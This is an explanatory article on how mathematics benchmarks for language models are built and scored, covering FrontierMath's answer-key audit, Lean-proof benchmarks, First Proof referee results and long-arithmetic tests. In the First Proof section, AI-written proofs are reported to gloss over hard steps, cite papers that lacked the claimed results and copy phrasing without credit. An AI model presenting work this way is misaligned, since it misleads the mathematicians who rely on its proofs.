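# Benchmarks of mathematical reasoning in language models, and how to test sequence prediction reliably

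## How a mathematics benchmark produces a score

A mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and usually report the percentage of questions each model got right. The questions may be school word problems, competition problems, arithmetic on long numbers, unsolved conjectures, or number sequences with the next term missing. Several pieces of software work in sequence to produce the percentage, and a fault in any of them can give a model credit for a problem it did not solve or deny it credit for one it did.

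Language models read and write text in tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character, and Anthropic estimates that a token in its Claude models is about 3.5 characters of English. A long number may take up several tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Many models write out their reasoning this way before answering, sometimes at great length. *OEIS-Equiv* (Lin and Chen, 2026) asked three such models to prove that pairs of short programs always compute the same numbers, and the median response length ranged from 60,800 to 114,000 tokens across the models.

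Some tests also let the model use tools. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave models a command line, a text editor, Python and a computer algebra system. Tools change what the score measures, because a model with Python can quickly check a guessed rule against fifty terms by running code, instead of having to do all the arithmetic in its own text.

### One question, from prompt to mark

A benchmark might ask for the next number in the sequence "2, 5, 10, 17, ?". Each term is one more than a square (1, 4, 9, 16), so the answer key lists 26 as the correct answer. Software called a harness sends the question to the model and collects the result. Inspect is an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems) and Meridian Labs. It divides an evaluation into a dataset of questions and target answers, a "solver" that gets a response from the model,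 and a scorer that marks the response.

The harness first adds instructions to the question to form the prompt. In Inspect's example for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the instructions include finishing with a line that reads "ANSWER:" followed by the answer. Small choices of wording can matter. If the question is only how the sequence continues, a model that has found the rule may reply "n² + 1" and never write 26. When the prompt offers four options, a model that hasn't found the rule will still pick 26 about a quarter of the time.

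The model then writes a response, for example that the differences are 3, 5 and 7, so the next difference is 9 and the next term is 26. It needs enough tokens to finish. Lin and Chen capped responses at 131,072 tokens, and one of their models, GLM-5.2, hit the cap on 71 of 200 tasks. A higher cap might not have helped much on their tasks, since most responses ended on their own and nearly all of those failed too. The companies that host models can also cause responses to be lost. *Why benchmarking is hard*, an account of running such tests by the research group Epoch AI, describes hosts that returned empty or cut-off responses well short of the limit. If the last line is missing, there is no answer to mark, even if the model worked out the rule. A model can also get credit without solving the problem if the harness allows web searches, because it may find the test and its answers online.

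The scorer then has to find the final answer in the response. The UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Scorers* page lists the methods that Inspect offers. One accepts the target anywhere in the response, so if the target is 26, a model that considers 26, rejects it and settles on 28 is marked correct. Another by default looks for the target at the end, so a model that replies "26, which is one more than five squared" is marked incorrect. A scorer that looks for the "ANSWER:" line marks a response without one as incorrect, even if the mathematics is correct.

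Once the scorer has an answer, it compares it with the answer key. This is mostly simple for whole numbers but harder for algebra, where the same expression can be written as different strings, such as 2x + 3 and 3 + 2x. The scorer in Inspect's MATH-500 example therefore makes a separate call to the model under test to ask whether its answer is equivalent to the one in the key. Some benchmarks have no answer key. Adamczewski's questions are conjectures that were open when other researchers collected them, and a program that checks formal proofs marks the answers.

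The answer key can also be too narrow. The running totals of the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 are 2, 5, 10, 17 and 28, so a model that answers 28 has a valid rule but is marked wrong. A correct 26 does not guarantee that the model has the intended rule, because only the answer is compared with the key. A model that used the odd prime powers (3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 17 and so on) as the differences would also answer 26, and would match n² + 1 until the eighth term, where it would give 67 instead of 65.

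Finally, the harness turns each mark into a number, normally 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and averages them. Some questions produce no mark, and the score depends on how they are treated. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four questions: one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one crash in the scoring code, and one response for which the model acting as grader gave no readable verdict. Inspect leaves out the last two and reports 1/2, or 50%. If the crash had come while the model was working, and the evaluator had chosen to mark the unfinished response, the result could have been 1/3. An evaluator who counted both failures as wrong answers would report 1/4. The model's performance is the same in each case, so evaluators should report how many questions the score includes.

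### Chance and repeated runs

The software usually chooses each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Third Bit's *How LLMs Work* explains that at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. At any temperature T above 0, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

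Suppose a model about to answer gives 26 a probability of 0.6 and 28 a probability of 0.4, and each number is a single token. At temperature 1 it answers 26 in 60% of runs. At temperature 0.5 the share is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. At temperature 0 it answers 26 every time, just as it would if it had given 26 a probability of 1.

Harnesses differ in their default temperature. Epoch AI compared four implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and found defaults of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. In its own mathematics runs, Epoch AI uses the default set by each model's provider. Temperature may have little effect on an average score. When Epoch AI varied both prompt and temperature for one model on GPQA-Diamond, the score ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, and the score varied about as much when neither setting changed.

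A single run can score high or low by chance, so evaluators often put each question to the model several times, which is called repeated sampling. According to Epoch AI, evaluators usually average 8 to 32 runs for GPQA-Diamond. The average estimates how often a single response is correct. Evaluators can also use the same runs to estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* shows how to report both from five runs.

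The two figures can differ widely. If each run is independent, the model that answers 26 with probability 0.6 has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. A model that is right only 20% of the time has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Pass@k makes sense when the user can easily tell which response is right, as with a formal proof that a computer can check. When nobody knows the next term of a sequence, the user can't tell which of five different guesses is right, so the plain average is less misleading.

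### Recall, execution and inference

Suppose every step works, the model answers 26, and the scorer marks it correct. The model could have reached that answer in at least three ways, each reflecting a different ability.

The model may have recalled the item. Mathleaks' *Pearson Algebra 2 Common Core, 2011*, a page of worked textbook solutions, gives the sequence 2, 5, 10, 17 in exercise 12 of a quiz, with the formula n² + 1 underneath. A model trained on this page, or one of the many like it, could reproduce the answer without doing any mathematics.

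The model may also have executed a procedure that the question stated. If the prompt says to start at 2 and keep adding the next odd number, beginning with 3, the model doesn't have to find the rule and only has to add to get 5, 10, 17, 26. This is still a real skill, and it gets hard when the numbers are long or there are many steps.

The third possibility is inference, where the model works out an unstated rule from the terms. Most people have this in mind when they set a sequence puzzle. *Where Induction Runs Out* (Ganeshan, 2026) makes much the same distinction between recognising a sequence and inducing its rule.

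A model may combine these abilities by recognising the squares from memory, inferring that each term is one more than a square, and then executing 25 + 1. If it infers the right rule but makes an arithmetic mistake, it scores 0 even though it succeeded at the harder part. Changing the question helps to distinguish the abilities. The sequence 10, 31, 66, 115 follows 7n² + 3 and continues with 178. It has the same kind of rule as the original but is much less likely to appear in a textbook, so a model that gets the original right and this one wrong probably relied on recall for the original. If the model also fails when the prompt includes the formula, the problem is with execution.

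Whether the difference matters depends on the user's task. Someone applying a known formula to a thousand cases should care about execution, and a student looking up the name of a famous sequence is well served by recall. A scientist with measurements that nobody has seen before needs inference, and a score based on recall would be badly misleading. Lin and Chen compare the situation to a student who has memorised the solutions to worked examples. Such a student may get the same marks as a classmate who understands the methods, until an exam includes a new kind of problem.

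### The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences

Whether a number sequence is familiar depends largely on one database, the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Neil Sloane began it in early 1964 as a graduate student at Cornell University. While working on his dissertation, he came across the sequence 1, 8, 78, 944 and wanted a formula for its terms. The library's books had similar sequences but not that one, so he started copying sequences onto file cards, according to the OEIS's own history. Sloane (2023) recalls in *“A Handbook of Integer Sequences” Fifty Years Later* that before his first book came out, a person who ran into 1, 2, 4, 9, 21, 51, 127 had no way of discovering that mathematicians had studied it since 1870.

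That book, published in 1973, held 2,372 sequences. A second, published with Simon Plouffe in 1995, held 5,487. The collection went online in 1996 as the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), and a non-profit foundation has owned it since 2009. Anyone who registers can propose a sequence, and volunteer editors review the proposals. *IntSeqBERT* (2026), a paper on machine learning with the database, counts 391,710 entries in January 2026, and Lin and Chen count 397,811 in July, so the OEIS was growing by about a thousand entries a month.

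Each OEIS entry has a permanent number that begins with A, a name and the sequence's opening terms. It may also have formulas, programs that compute the terms, comments, references, links to related entries and a history of edits. The entry for *a(n) = n^2 + 1*, for example, lists the first 51 terms and links to a table that runs to n = 1000. One of its formulas is a recurrence, a rule that computes each term from earlier ones: a(n) = a(n−1) + 2n − 1. Since a(4) = 17, a(5) = 17 + 9 = 26.

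An entry also gives its offset, the index of its first term. Here the offset is 0 and the first term is 1, so 26 is a(5) but the sixth number in the list. This makes off-by-one errors easy, and entries can also change. In March 2014, a contributor added a 0 to the front of the OEIS's *Sum of the first n primes*. The value of a(5) was still 28, but the fifth number in the list changed from 28 to 17. A test that identified its answers by their place in the list would then have had a wrong answer key.

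The OEIS is a convenient source of sequence questions because it has hundreds of thousands of sequences, most with a definition that a computer can follow. The OEIS Foundation also offers a compressed file of all the terms, which it updates daily, so both question writers and people collecting training data can easily get them.

### Training cutoffs and leakage

A model's training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered its training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 for that later model. A sequence that first appeared in the OEIS in March 2026 is therefore too recent to be in the older model's training data, but it may be in the newer model's. Comparing the two models on that sequence could favour the newer one even if it reasons no better.

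Leakage is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data or in sources it can look up. It can eventually affect even a test of unsolved problems. Adamczewski points out that once somebody resolves a conjecture, the proof may enter the training data of later models, which could then reproduce it instead of finding it. He suggests dropping every conjecture resolved before a model's cutoff and comparing all the models on the rest. That works for questions whose answers have a clear publication date. It does not help with a sequence such as 2, 5, 10, 17, which is older than any language model, even if the question written around it is new.

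Three kinds of fault can make these scores untrustworthy. Tests can leak, scorers can extract the wrong part of a response or fail to recognise a correct answer, and questions can be ill-posed, with more than one defensible answer. Number sequences are vulnerable to all three, because their terms are public, a typical response contains many numbers that a scorer could mistake for the answer, and no finite list of terms determines the next one.

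## Choosing among benchmarks of mathematical problems

The best-known mathematics benchmarks consist of problems stated in words with short answers, and they go out of date quickly. Once every leading model scores near 100%, a benchmark is saturated and can no longer show which model is better. Researchers have responded by writing harder problems and, more recently, by asking for proofs instead of answers.

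### School and competition problems

OpenAI released GSM8K in 2021. It has about 8,500 school word problems, roughly 1,300 for testing and the rest for training. For example, a model might have to work out how many pencils are left when a teacher buys 5 boxes of 12 and gives 2 pencils to each of 23 pupils (5 × 12 − 2 × 23 = 14). Every answer is a number, so marking is simple.

MATH, from the same year, has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. Its answers include fractions, intervals and algebraic expressions, which are easy to score incorrectly. Many evaluators save money by using MATH-500, a subset of 500 test problems.

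The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is an exam for strong high-school students. Each exam has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct. The two versions given each year provide evaluators with 30 new problems, but the problems and solutions are soon online. Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a small difference in scores is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

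These sets are now mostly of historical interest. High-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement of a later benchmark of open problems. By the end of 2025, the leading models were close to full marks on all three. The older sets are still useful for testing small models and as an easy check of a harness. If a leading model gets only 70% on GSM8K, the most likely cause is a fault in the prompt or the scorer.

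### FrontierMath and its faulty answer key

Epoch AI built FrontierMath to be much harder. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. When the benchmark launched in November 2024, Epoch AI reported that models solved less than 2% of the problems.

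The marking still relies on a short answer. The model can run Python while it works, and it submits a Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or a symbolic expression. The answers can be very large, which makes blind guessing hopeless, but a model may still find an easier route than the author intended. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a preliminary analysis suggesting that GPT-5.4 had found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

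This kind of marking is only as good as the answer key. At launch, Epoch AI put the error rate at about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026 it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. A human review followed, and on 12 June Epoch AI released a corrected version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives these counts:

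| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The audit changed or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%), including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4 (38%). If the errors in those 19 problems had each caused the scorer to reject a correct answer, a model that solved every Tier 4 problem as its author intended would have scored 62%.

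Errors like these also shrink the measured differences between strong models. Suppose two models can solve 75% and 88% of the problems, and 38% of the answers in the key are wrong, spread evenly. The models would score about 47% and 55%, so a gap of 13 points shrinks to 8. A weak model that can solve 5% of the problems would lose only 2 points. This may be why the errors mattered little at first, when no model could solve more than a few problems.

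One model's Tier 4 score reportedly rose from 35% to 73% after the audit. Two Tier 4 problems are public and don't count towards scores, so these percentages correspond to about 17 of 48 problems before the audit and 30 of 41 after. If the model had solved none of the seven removed problems, dropping them would have raised its score to 17 of 41, or 41%. Getting all 12 corrected problems right as well would have raised it to 29 of 41, or 71%. The reported rise is therefore about the most that the corrections alone could explain, and chance or a change in settings may have contributed.

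Epoch AI had already found faults on a smaller scale. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two corrections made in January 2026. After Epoch AI fixed an error in the scorer, five models (or settings of the same model) gained credit for answers they had already given. The other correction was to a faulty question, and Epoch AI had to run the stronger models again. Epoch AI also fixed a misstated public problem, for which several models had given 281,718,171,540, the correct answer to the problem as written.

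An evaluator can look for such errors by listing the questions on which several strong models agree with each other but not with the answer key. Someone who knows the mathematics should then check the question and the answer. The method will miss cases where the models share a mistake or the key happens to match a flawed question, but it takes much less work than reviewing every problem.

The corrected FrontierMath is also close to saturation. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports Epoch AI's scores for Claude Fable 5 as 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, where GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a Tier 4 score of 98% for that model, which leaves roughly one problem unsolved. Tier 4 can still be used to rank weaker models, but it leaves almost no room to measure better ones. Scores from before and after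 June 2026 are not comparable, because part of any rise comes from the new answer key.

### Formal proofs of open conjectures

A correct short answer doesn't show that the model had a valid argument. Several newer benchmarks therefore require a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Researchers can then use problems that nobody has solved, because the checker needs only the statement and the proof. A model that guesses whether a conjecture is true must still prove or disprove it.

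OEIS Open uses 492 conjectures about sequences in the OEIS. Other researchers had Google's Gemini model choose 500 interesting but not famous conjectures from 2,649 open ones and translate them into Lean. Eight were later excluded for technical reasons. Adamczewski found that, with a budget of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%.

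He also tested models on a random subset of 100 conjectures with a budget of $200 each. Scores ranged from 29% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 44% for Claude Fable 5, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 43%. In August 2026 the benchmark could separate strong models from weaker ones but not the top two, and developers have released stronger models since. The share of conjectures resolved rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, so two scores are comparable only at the same budget.

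Most of these conjectures have probably received little attention from mathematicians. Zhi-Wei Sun alone proposed 37% of them, and the OEIS entries for 47% list no links or references. A high score shows that a model can do new mathematics at modest cost, but not that it can solve problems that experts have been stuck on.

FrontierMath Erdős is much harder. Its 68 conjectures come from the hundreds of problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects these problems, chose those that seemed hardest and most interesting among the ones still open in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, or 3%, and the other four resolved none.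 The run cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution.

The budget affected even this small result. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the harness used those of an older model, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. During the run the model also disproved a 1931 conjecture by Erdős about sets such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every choice of members has a different sum. That attempt cost $405 at the true prices, which was over the $300 budget, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score.

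They then made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, spending over $220,000 in all, and the total number of conjectures resolved rose to five. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the five in every attempt, and two others in only one of three attempts. A single run can therefore miss problems the model can solve.

Open problems may be solved after a benchmark is published. By 29 October 2026 people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) results page, which credits many of the solutions to a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. Dropping the solved problems, as Adamczewski suggests for OEIS Open, would leave 51 for comparing models trained after the release. These are probably harder on average, since easier problems tend to be solved first, and the benchmark could end up with too few solvable problems to distinguish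 between models.

Formal benchmarks can also contain faulty problems, because the checker can confirm that a proof matches the Lean statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If a sequence a(n) contains 3 but not 5, the conjecture that a(n) − 5 is never 0 is true in ordinary arithmetic. A careless translation using natural numbers makes it false, and a model could disprove it in a line or two.

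Bloom reviewed every statement in FrontierMath Erdős that Epoch AI had translated by machine. Adamczewski did not review the OEIS Open statements and thinks some are probably wrong. He checked Claude Opus 4.8's proofs with a second program. Submissions to five conjectures failed because of an unusual defect in the conjectures' Lean statements, while two proofs that the first program had lacked the resources to check passed. The score fell by a reassuringly small amount, from 147 to 144.

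Companies also announce solutions outside any benchmark. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems in OpenAI's October release and note that 42% came with complete Lean proofs. When they wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The release also gave the number of problems attempted, about 4,000. Many announcements omit that number, which readers need to calculate a success rate.

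Another way to test models on unsolved problems is to ask for an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that a program can check. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems does this. The method avoids the work of writing a formal proof, but most open problems are not about finding such an object. Epoch AI also estimates that 10% to 40% of the benchmark's problems have no solution of the required form. In July 2026 it removed two problems because their checking programs could not reliably recognise a correct solution.

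### Human referees and negative marks

First Proof, a project led by four mathematicians, has experts read the proofs instead. Contributors supply problems from their own research that they have solved but whose solutions they have not published, so every problem has an answer and none should be in the training data. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2026 test in which thirty referees marked 39 solutions from four AI systems without knowing which system had written each one. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was correct or needed only minor revisions.

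The referees noticed flaws that a proof checker or an answer key would miss. The AI systems' solutions often gave routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest ones with only a reference to "standard arguments". Some cited papers that did not contain the claimed results. Several borrowed phrasing and even labels from a contributor's earlier paper without citing it, which would count as plagiarism if a human author did it.

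For the third batch, in October 2026, the organisers changed the scoring to discourage bluffing, using a scale from −1 to 1. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that an incorrect solution could receive a negative mark for correctness, while a blank or an admitted partial result received zero. If a correct proof earns 1 and an incorrect one −1, a system with probability p of being right has an expected mark of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so it should submit only when p is above one half. Under ordinary marking, where a wrong answer scores 0, it should always submit.

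A solution passed if the referees' average mark for correctness was at least 0.5. The five systems did as follows:

| System | Main models used | Passed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The number of passes does not reflect the new penalty, because a blank and a wrong proof both fail. Siege submitted only five solutions and three passed, giving it 3 out of 10. A mathematician who has to read the output may still prefer Siege to a system that submits ten proofs and gets four right, so it helps to look at the average marks as well as the passes.

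The harness also made a large difference. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil passed two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, but cost $1,888 compared with $36. MerLean, which used the same model, did worse than the model alone. The systems had different resources, too, since only ProofCouncil, GPT-6 Astra and MerLean ran with web search on (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026).

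First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch. This probably reflects progress, but the problems, the length limit and the marking had all changed, and *From Solvers to Research* argues against combining the two batches into one success rate. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system in October, so this benchmark may also need harder questions soon. The next batch is due in January 2027.

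### What each way of marking costs

| | Short answer | Lean proof | Expert referees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of marking | Almost nothing per response, but a good key is expensive | Little per proof, though the models' attempts are expensive | About 30 experts for each batch |
| Can a guess score? | Yes, if the answer is small or easy to conjecture | No | Seldom, but a fluent proof may hide a gap |
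| Need for secrecy | For as long as the test is in use | None, until someone publishes a proof | Until the test is over |
| Can others repeat the marking? | Yes, if they have the questions and key | Yes, exactly | Partly, since new referees may disagree |

A model with a correct argument can still score low if it fails to write the argument in Lean, perhaps because Lean's library lacks a standard theorem that the argument needs. Adamczewski and Bloom think this could make their scores substantially too low. Referees can accept an ordinary written proof and recognise one that is nearly right, but someone has to recruit them again for every new system. Short answers are by far the easiest to mark, and are a sensible choice when the answer key is reliable and the conclusion drawn from the score doesn't depend on how the model reached its answers.

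### Private and public test sets

The main reason to keep a test private is to prevent leakage. Even a private question may leak, because the evaluator has to send it to the company that runs the model. First Proof asked its contributors to use AI systems only when the provider kept no data. This ruled out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the strongest models, for its preliminary tests.

The funder of a test may also have access to its problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned the original 300 problems, owns them, and can see the questions and solutions for all but 50. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed that only Epoch AI would use them.

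The held-out problems allow a check on whether this access helped. In the old Tier 4, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 scored problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them among the 20 that OpenAI could not see. It therefore solved 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of the others, whereas a model that had learned the answers would be expected to do better on the problems OpenAI could see. The numbers are small and the two groups may differ in difficulty, but a benchmark without a held-out set would not allow this comparison.

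The case against private tests is that outsiders can't examine the questions. FrontierMath's errors remained for a year and a half while only 12 of its 350 problems were public. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that readers also can't judge what a score means without knowing what sort of problems the model solved. But publishing problems isn't enough to get errors fixed. The same post points out that the first public sample problem contained a meaningless formula, which apparently nobody had reported to the authors before.

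First Proof's approach gets most of the benefits of both. It keeps the problems secret until the test is over, then publishes the problems, solutions, referee reports and logs, but it needs new problems each time. An organisation that can't produce new problems for every test could publish a sample of its questions, keep the rest private, and pay an outside expert to check the answers to the private questions. The sample should be random, since hand-picked examples may be easier or more carefully written than the rest.

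### Which benchmark to use

GSM8K and MATH-500 are cheap and adequate for checking a harness or following a small model's progress. The latest AIME papers and FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 suit mid-range models. Comparing the strongest models probably requires open problems. OEIS Open is likely to give more varied scores than FrontierMath Erdős, where most models have scored zero, but success on FrontierMath Erdős means much more. Either can cost about $20,000 per model, assuming the 100-conjecture version of OEIS Open and the full budget of $200 per conjecture. First Proof, particularly its referee reports, suits evaluators who want to know whether mathematicians could use a model's proofs.

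None of these benchmarks is a good test of whether a model can infer a rule from data. For example, if a competition question is to find the tenth term of a sequence that starts at 3 and rises by 4 each time, the model is given the rule and only has to apply it.

Even OEIS Open, which is entirely about sequences, gives the model each sequence's definition and asks for a proof of something about it. Models may well look for patterns while working on these problems, for example by computing small cases and guessing a formula. But the score doesn't measure this step separately, and a model that is excellent at proofs could do well without being especially good at finding patterns.

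Finding a rule in a list of numbers is closer to making a conjecture than to proving one. Abouzaid and colleagues test only proofs, and say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI systems can come up with interesting conjectures. For number sequences, an evaluator can run a narrower test by hiding some terms and checking whether the model predicts them.

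## Testing arithmetic on written numbers

Evaluators can test whether a model calculates correctly, separately from whether it can find a rule, by asking directly for sums and products. They can generate as many questions as they like and compute the answers with an ordinary program, so errors like those in FrontierMath's answer key are easy to avoid. The score depends heavily on the operation, the number of digits, how evaluators choose the numbers, and whether the model may reason at length or use a calculator.

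*How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MATH 401, an early test of this kind. It contains Euler's equation and 16 groups of 25 expressions, which range from sums of numbers no larger than 10 to logarithms and powers of decimals. GPT-4 scored 84% and ChatGPT 74%, but both got every product of integers up to 100,000 wrong. For 71,786 × 21,638, ChatGPT gave 1,551,402,068. The correct answer is 1,553,305,468, so ChatGPT got the first three digits and the last two right.

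Those scores are now out of date, but the test also showed how much the prompt can matter. LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta, scored 28% when the prompt opened with a typesetting command for equations and 5% when it opened with "Calculate:". The scorer accepted only answers within 0.001 of the correct one, so a model that rounded 1 ÷ 3 to 0.33 got no credit. Asking ChatGPT for four decimal places improved its results on division.

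### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested only addition, using 100 pairs of numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asking each model for the sum and nothing else. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that could not run code, and most of the models already made some errors at 20 digits. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

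Most of the errors were of two types. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number relative to the other. For example, when asked for 555,555 + 123,456, it might in effect add 1,234,560 instead of 123,456 and begin its answer with 179011. In a close carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10. Together these accounted for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 63% of GPT-5's.

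About one column in five adds up to 9 or 10. Bie and colleagues suggest that a model has roughly the same chance p of an error at each of these columns, so it gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, a 20-digit sum with four such columns comes out right 96% of the time, and a 100-digit sum with twenty of them 82% of the time. The model is as accurate at each column of the longer sum, but it has more chances to fail, and exact match gives no credit for the other 99 digits when one is wrong. The formula fits some models better than others, and several made fewer errors than it predicts at the last of these columns.

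### Carries and digit order

People add from right to left because carries move in that direction. In 3,572 + 2,429, every column passes a carry to the next until the last:

| Column | Sum | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 + 9 = 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens | 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 6 | 0 |

The sum of 3,572 and 2,429 is 6,001. A model that answers immediately has to write the 6 first. To know that this digit is 6 and not 5, the model needs the carry from the hundreds, which depends on the carry from the tens, which depends on the carry from the units. If the second number were 2,427, the answer would be 5,999, and every digit would be different.

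Writing the answer backwards, as 1, 0, 0, 6, removes this difficulty, because each digit then depends only on its own column and a carry the model has already had to work out. Researchers who train small models on arithmetic therefore often reverse the digits, but a tester who asks a finished model to do so may lower its score. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested a small open model, Olmo 3 7B, on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. It got 86% right in the usual format, 57% when it had to write the answer backwards, and 56% when the prompt put a vertical bar between the digits of each operand. Each format was tested on different sums, but that probably doesn't explain such large gaps. The model has presumably seen far more numbers written the usual way.

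The order in which an answer's digits are written does not determine how a model learns to add. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), small models trained on sums of four numbers learned the leading digits first, whether the answers were written forwards or backwards.

### Reasoning and calculators

A model that writes out its reasoning can add the columns in any order and copy the answer at the end. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, measured how much this helps. In a study first released in October 2025, they gave eight models 500 questions per task, using whole numbers and decimals with up to 15 significant digits. They ran several of the models both with long reasoning and with little or none:

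| Model | Addition, little or no reasoning | Addition, long reasoning | Multiplication, little or no reasoning | Multiplication, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 91.0% | 20.6% | 42.2% |

Of these four models, GPT-5 is the worst at multiplication without long reasoning and easily the best with it, so a comparison that doesn't state the reasoning setting is close to meaningless. GPT-5 used an average of 8,749 tokens per product with long reasoning and 21 without.

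In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) measured how quickly models' accuracy falls as multiplication problems get larger. They gave each problem an "arithmetic load", the total number of digits multiplied by the number of nonzero digits. The load is 4 × 4 = 16 for 47 × 36, and 8 × 8 = 64 for two four-digit numbers without zeros. They then fitted a curve to each model's results to find the load at which accuracy falls to 50%. That load was about 53 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 69 for GPT-5.4, 70 for Grok 4.20 and 74 for Qwen3-VL-235B.

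Accuracy can fall steeply as the numbers get longer. GPT-5.4's fitted curve gives 99% accuracy on products of two three-digit numbers without zeros, 68% with four digits and less than 1% with five. A test that used only one length could therefore make the model look nearly perfect or almost incapable of multiplication. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors up to a load of 100 and began to fail only around 360, which corresponds to a product of two ten-digit numbers. It also used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models, so longer reasoning probably explains much of its lead.

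The load predicts accuracy fairly well, but it is only a rough guide to difficulty. By this measure, 4,000 × 3,000 is as hard as 47 × 36, although it needs one multiplication of digits instead of four. Balter and colleagues also presented the problems as images and audio, and confirmed that the models could read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time. Most of the wrong answers must therefore have come from the calculation.

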